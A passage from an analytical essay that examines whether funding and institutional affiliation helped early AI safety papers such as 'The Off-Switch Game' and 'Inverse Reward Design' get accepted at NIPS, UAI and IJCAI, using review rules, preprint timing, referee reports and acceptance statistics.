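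Money may no longer be the main shortage. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had too few staff to assess proposals and had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. If so, a few grantmakers still have a lot of influence, because researchers they turn down or never get round to may have few other sources of funding. In the discussion of *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of short posts by an Open Philanthropy staff member, one commenter recalled that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. The commenter was describing past practice, including the years when the first safety centres got their money.

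The field has also built more of its own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults by working outside it, and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Campos and Schiff mention training programmes and research forums that operate without formal peer review. Researchers who published in 2016 and 2017 were less insular in this respect than many of their successors, because they sent their papers to referees who had no stake in the subject.

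The companies have become far richer than any donor, and Campos and Schiff think the companies are better placed to attract researchers and give them access to the best models. The next large donors may come from the companies too. Anthropic's co-founders, including Amodei, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, researchers will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, but more of them will depend on money made by selling AI.

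## Did affiliation make acceptance easier?

Donors and employers could pay for research, but referees and conference chairs decided whether it reached a main track. Any AI researcher would have recognised DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley and Oxford. Referees may have favoured papers because they came from these places, or these places may have helped their researchers write papers that referees would have accepted from anyone. Outsiders would be at a disadvantage either way, but only favouritism would mean the conferences judged papers unfairly.

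### What the referees and chairs could see

All three conferences that accepted the four best-known papers used double-blind review. UAI's *Call for Papers* (2016) required authors to omit their identities and affiliations from the submission, as did IJCAI (2017). NIPS's *Author / Submission / Reviewer Instructions* also required authors to leave out acknowledgments and to describe their own earlier work in the third person. A NIPS referee who read only the submission therefore did not know who had funded it, so FLI's funding could not affect that referee's judgment.

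Preprints weakened this protection. NIPS let authors post a preprint at any time (*Call for Papers*, 2016). It asked referees not to look for preprints, but a referee who already knew of one could still review the paper. NIPS kept the same rule the next year (*Call for Papers*, 2017). IJCAI's programme chair, Sierra (2017), wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions* that the anonymity rule covered only the submitted paper, and that IJCAI would tell its committee not to use search engines to identify authors.

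The area chairs who decided which papers to accept at NIPS 2016 knew who had written them. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, by Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2018), reports that the 100 area chairs, all senior researchers, each handled 20 to 30 submissions. They picked one referee for each paper by hand, then decided in pairs which papers to accept. They also had a lot of discretion. According to the organisers' account, *The review process for NIPS 2016* (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, 2016), there was no cut-off score, and the referees' comments, the authors' replies and the discussions all played an important part.

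So Berkeley's name could have helped *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* even if no referee guessed where the paper came from.

### How hard it was to get in

| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAI 2015 | 291 | 99 | 34% |
| NIPS 2016 | 2,425 | 568 | 23% |
| IJCAI 2017, main track | 2,540 | 660 | 26% |
| NIPS 2017 | 3,240 | 679 | 21% |

The UAI figures, from UAI's *Submission Stats* (2015), are for the year before Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. ML Anthology's *UAI 2016* lists 100 papers, so if the number of submissions was about the same as in 2015, UAI again accepted roughly a third. That made it the easiest of these conferences to get into. Both *Safely Interruptible Agents* and MIRI's grain-of-truth paper appeared there.

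UAI's priorities also suited a new subject. Its *Reviewing Criteria* (2016) called novelty "arguably the single most important criterion" and told referees to reward papers that departed from the natural next step in a given problem. Orseau and Armstrong had defined a new property and proved that some well-known algorithms had it, so referees following those instructions would probably have favored their paper.

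*The Off-Switch Game* appeared at IJCAI in a favourable year. The conference's theme for 2017 was autonomy, and according to the programme, IJCAI's *26th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the organisers wanted debate about the "limits and safeguards" that autonomous AI systems need. A paper about when a robot will let people switch it off fitted that theme very well, regardless of who wrote it.

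IJCAI also had a separate track on AI and autonomy, with 12 papers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a safety paper whose authors included Krakovna, Orseau and Legg of DeepMind, appeared there rather than in the main track. The special track had its own call for papers, so the authors probably chose it, and this isn't evidence that the main track rejected DeepMind's work. A count of main-track papers therefore depends partly on where people chose to submit.

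### When the authors' names became public

| Paper | Submission deadline | Earliest known public version or announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | 1 March 2016 | 1 June 2016, after UAI's decision on 6 May |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 20 May 2016 | 9 June 2016, 20 days after the deadline |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 20 February 2017 | November 2016, about three months before the deadline |
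| *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* | 19 May 2017 | April 2017, before the deadline |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 19 May 2017 | 12 June 2017, 24 days after the deadline |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | 19 May 2017 | 8 November 2017, after NIPS had accepted it |

The referees of *Safely Interruptible Agents* probably had the fewest outside clues to who wrote it. UAI sent authors its decisions almost four weeks before MIRI announced the paper, and newspapers covered it later still. But a specialist could have guessed, because very few people had written about interrupting AI systems or about universal agents. The third-person rule hides little when a paper builds on the work of two people who are obviously likely authors.

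*The Off-Switch Game* was the easiest to trace to its authors. Besides posting the preprint, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the workshop version on 4 February, about two weeks before IJCAI's deadline. Hadfield-Menell also gave a talk on the idea, and MIRI put the slides on its website. An IJCAI referee with any interest in the subject might well have known who wrote the paper.

The Berkeley group posted the preprint of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on 9 June, while NIPS was still organising its reviews. According to von Luxburg and colleagues, authors were withdrawing papers for a couple of weeks after the deadline, and NIPS also had to match about 2,400 papers with referees. Most referees had probably not finished their reports when the preprint appeared, so they could have seen it in time for it to affect what they wrote.

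The human-preferences paper had the most publicity during review, because Christiano and colleagues posted it on the day of DeepMind's announcement. A referee who followed AI news would almost certainly have seen it. The submission itself would have revealed less about where Christiano and colleagues worked. They ran their experiments through OpenAI's software, but it was free and many other groups used it.

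*Inverse Reward Design* is the most useful case because, as far as we know, referees had no preprint to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already labelled it as a NIPS paper when they posted it. It did better than you might expect from the other two papers by these groups at NIPS 2016 or 2017, receiving one of the conference's 40 oral presentations, which went to about 1.2% of submissions. If authors' names persuaded referees, this paper should have had the hardest time, since its authors were the hardest to identify. A referee might still have recognised it as a sequel to the group's earlier work, though. The people who chose the oral presentations also knew the authors' names in 2016, and probably did in 2017.

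### Preprints at NIPS 2017

The chairs of NIPS 2017 checked how papers with preprints had done. According to the conference's opening slides, *Opening remarks* (2017), authors had posted 43% of submissions online.

| Submissions | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- |
| Not posted online | 15% |
| Posted online, but not seen by the referees | 25% |
| Posted online and seen | 35% |

The gap between 15% and 25% can't be due to referees recognising a preprint, because it compares unposted papers with posted papers that the referees had not seen. It is therefore not strong evidence that referees favour authors they recognise. Authors may be more likely to post work they are confident about, or strong groups may post more often. Area chairs who know the authors could also have contributed to the gap.

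Some of the gap between 25% and 35% could be favouritism, but referees are also more likely to have heard of good papers, because people talk about them. So 10 percentage points is probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of seeing a preprint than to an estimate of it. The chairs evidently agreed, because they wrote that many hypotheses were consistent with the numbers.

We can also work out roughly how many preprints referees saw. Posted papers as a whole had an acceptance rate of 29%. If a share x of them had been seen, then

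35x + 25(1 − x) = 29

which gives x = 0.4. So referees had seen about 40% of the posted papers, or 17% of all submissions. (The slides also give a figure of 10% for "saw", which may count individual referees or reports instead of papers.) The human-preferences paper was almost certainly among the 17%.

### What the referees wrote

NIPS published the referees' reports on papers it accepted, including ten on the three papers from Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind. In those ten reports, no referee guessed at the authors, their institutions or their funders. This is only weak evidence that identity didn't matter, because a referee who favoured a paper because they recognised whose it was would have had good reason not to say so in a report the authors would read.

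Some of the referees' reports were unenthusiastic. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, received four. One referee thought the work seemed novel but wanted an experiment with real data. Another had a "quite mixed" opinion and found the theoretical results straightforward. A third also thought the theory was not particularly deep, and said the paper's value depended on how realistic its model was. The fourth doubted the overall contribution and wrote that the proof of the first theorem was "either wrong or not clear enough".

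This last objection alone could have led to rejection, since NIPS had warned authors that a wrong proof might be enough. The area chairs must have decided that the proof was sound, that the authors could repair it, or that the referee had misunderstood it. All four referees described themselves as confident, the middle of three levels, and none as an expert, so the area chairs had some reason to rely on their own judgment.

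Christiano and colleagues had a similar reception in 2017. One referee called the problem important, recommended acceptance, and predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community". A second wrote only a few sentences and considered the method a trivial extension of earlier work. The third called the paper clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and found it suspicious that agents trained on simulated preferences sometimes did better than those trained on the true reward.

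The prediction about attention is the closest thing in the ten reports to a sign that a referee had seen the publicity. It could equally be taken at face value, as a referee's correct guess that other researchers would be interested.

*Inverse Reward Design* got warmer reviews. One referee called it novel and thought-provoking, and another found it well written and relevant to real problems. The third liked the idea but thought the central section was badly confused, apparently because the paper used the same symbol in two ways. After Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replied, that referee understood the section much better and changed the score.

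Two of the three papers were accepted although about half or more of their referees had serious reservations. Favouritism by area chairs could explain this, but area chairs have to accept some papers that divide the referees, and an unusual paper is more likely to do so than a routine one. NIPS also accepted the EPFL group's paper despite its referees' reservations. Since NIPS published reports only for accepted papers, we can't check whether a paper from an unknown group would have been accepted despite the same complaints.

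### Experiments on names and on luck

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on referees and prestige, run at a conference on web search and data mining. Each submission went to four referees, two of whom could see who the authors were. Those two were more likely than the others to recommend papers from well-known places. The odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies.

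Odds are not the same as probabilities. If a blind referee would recommend a paper 21% of the time, the odds are 21 to 79, or about 0.27. Multiplying by 2.10 gives odds of 0.56, or a probability of about 36%. For a top university, the probability would be about 30%. These are large effects for a single referee, but they may not carry over to the final decision, which depends on several people.

This is good evidence that prestige can sway referees who know about it. We can't infer from it how often that happened to the early safety papers, because their referees weren't supposed to know who had written them. However, when Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues anonymously surveyed referees at two computer science conferences for *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (2022), more than a third admitted to having searched online for a paper they were reviewing.

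Decisions by chairs are harder to study. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) analysed submissions from 2017 to 2020 to another large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. They found signs of strong institutional bias in which papers were accepted, even after controlling for quality. No measure of quality is perfect, so some of this apparent bias could be real differences between papers. Shah and colleagues looked for bias between research areas, not institutions, at NIPS 2016 and found none.

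Luck probably mattered at least as much as affiliation. In 2014 the chairs of NIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Most submissions are rejected, and the committees could easily agree on the weak ones, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 39% of the submissions, so they did only moderately better than chance.

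Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. The two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review process. Shah and colleagues found that referees disagreed less at NIPS 2016 than in 2015, but they had no second committee to compare with.

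If each of the three NIPS papers from Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind had an even chance with a second committee, the chance of all three getting in again would be one in eight. *Inverse Reward Design* probably had a better than even chance, given its oral presentation, and the two papers with lukewarm reviews perhaps had a worse one.

### Why a few acceptances prove little

These groups had three papers accepted at a conference that rejects nearly four in five. Whether that suggests an advantage depends on how many safety papers they submitted, which the conferences do not publish.

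Suppose that an ordinary paper had a 22% chance at NIPS in these years, and that favouritism would double this to 44%. If the groups submitted only the three papers that got in, the probability of three acceptances is

0.22³ ≈ 1.1% without favouritism

0.44³ ≈ 8.5% with favouritism

The result is eight times as likely with favouritism, which would be fairly strong evidence for it.

Now suppose they submitted 14 papers and NIPS rejected 11. There are 364 ways to choose which three of the 14 get in, so the probability of exactly three acceptances is

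364 × 0.22³ × 0.78¹¹ ≈ 25% without favouritism

364 × 0.44³ × 0.56¹¹ ≈ 5% with favouritism

The same three papers are now almost five times as likely without favouritism as with it. Three acceptances suggest favouritism if there were nine or fewer submissions, and count against it if there were ten or more. Few people worked on the subject at the time, so the true number may well have been below ten, but that is a guess. It is also unclear which submissions to count, because Abbeel's group submitted many robotics papers and someone would have to decide which were about safety.

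Even a complete list of submissions might not help much, because the numbers are so small. If the well-known groups submitted six safety papers and got three accepted, while everyone else submitted five and got one accepted, the acceptance rates would be 50% and 20%. But if you picked four of those 11 papers at random, three or more would come from the well-known groups about 35% of the time.

More seriously, the calculation treats a 44% chance as a sign of favouritism, but a group that wrote better papers would have the same high acceptance rate.

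### Help before the paper reached a referee

The Berkeley group had experience publishing at NIPS. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2016 Venue Overview* lists seven accepted papers by Abbeel, the second-highest number on its list, so his doctoral students could get informed advice on what NIPS referees wanted. They also had many colleagues to ask. The same overview counts Berkeley 61 times among the affiliations on accepted papers, and Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2017 Venue Overview* counts Berkeley 74 times and DeepMind 95 times. Safety researchers at both institutions therefore worked among people who regularly published at NIPS. These totals can't show that referees favoured either institution, because they leave out rejected papers and large institutions submit a lot.

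That kind of experience probably affected how the Berkeley group presented its ideas. When Hadfield-Menell recalled what could not have passed peer review in 2015, he didn't say whether referees had rejected an earlier version or whether he and his advisers had expected rejection and not tried. The caution may also have hurt the paper. One NIPS referee complained that the first example came only on page 6, asked why the game was important, and wanted to read more about King Midas, the legendary king who regretted getting exactly what he had asked for.

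Skill also mattered after submission. The referee who changed the score for *Inverse Reward Design* did so because the authors explained their notation well. Shah and colleagues found that scores at NIPS 2016 changed little after authors replied, so referees did not routinely change them as a courtesy. Authors who have been through review many times are presumably better at telling which complaint they need to answer.

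NIPS did give newcomers a way to learn this. In 2016 it asked at least one author of every submission to volunteer as a referee, and 827 doctoral students wrote reports as volunteers. So a researcher from an unknown group could see how other referees argued about a paper. In 2017 NIPS dropped the volunteers and used only what its chairs called expert reviewers, which presumably made it harder for outsiders to get this experience.

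Computing power explains very little, since even the human-preferences experiments were within a university's budget. Paid time mattered more, partly because reviewing involves luck. If a good paper has an even chance each time, submitting it twice gives a 75% chance of getting it in somewhere, and submitting it three times gives 88%. A salaried researcher or a student with a fellowship can wait six months and try again, while someone who works on the subject in the evenings may give up. But MIRI's researchers also had salaries, so paid time alone was not enough to produce a run of main-track papers.

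Talks and workshops gave authors a chance to hear objections before a referee raised them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had several such chances with *The Off-Switch Game*, though it is hard to show that anything they heard led them to change the paper. FHI and DeepMind's monthly seminars could have helped Orseau and Armstrong in the same way, if the seminars had begun in time.

The evidence suggests that affiliation was more likely to bring authors help with their papers than favouritism from referees. The group's most successful paper was the one whose authorship was best hidden, and NIPS accepted a paper from EPFL, which had no safety centre. Open Philanthropy had hoped that a centre at a major university would make the subject respectable, but blind referees could not see a paper's link to CHAI. Favouritism by area chairs is harder to rule out, because they knew the authors' names,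 had wide discretion, and accepted two papers over serious objections.

The EPFL researchers also worked at a well-known institution, though, and presumably had much of the same help with writing as the Berkeley group. Every known main-track paper had at least one author from such an institution.

### Records that would settle it

The most useful record would list every safety paper submitted to these conferences from 2015 to 2017, including the rejected ones, with the referees' scores and the area chairs' reasons. The NIPS programme chairs could see all of this for submissions to NIPS. Von Luxburg and colleagues organised an exhibition of papers that NIPS rejected in 2016, but only for authors who chose to take part, and people with a reputation to protect may have been less willing to publicise a rejection.

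The Berkeley group, DeepMind, OpenAI, FHI and MIRI could supply part of the list by publishing their own submissions from those years. That would show whether three acceptances at NIPS came from three attempts or from 14, and whether MIRI's papers were rejected by main-track referees or never reached them.

Separating favouritism from quality would require showing the same papers to referees with and without the authors' names, as Tomkins and colleagues did, and doing the same with area chairs. The early safety papers are now too well known for this to be done properly, but a conference could still test new ones. A better way to measure how much an institution helps with the writing would be to follow people who moved. Leike went from the Australian National University to FHI and then to DeepMind within about a year. A full record of what he submitted from each place, and what referees thought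 of it, would be more informative than another comparison of famous names with unknown ones.
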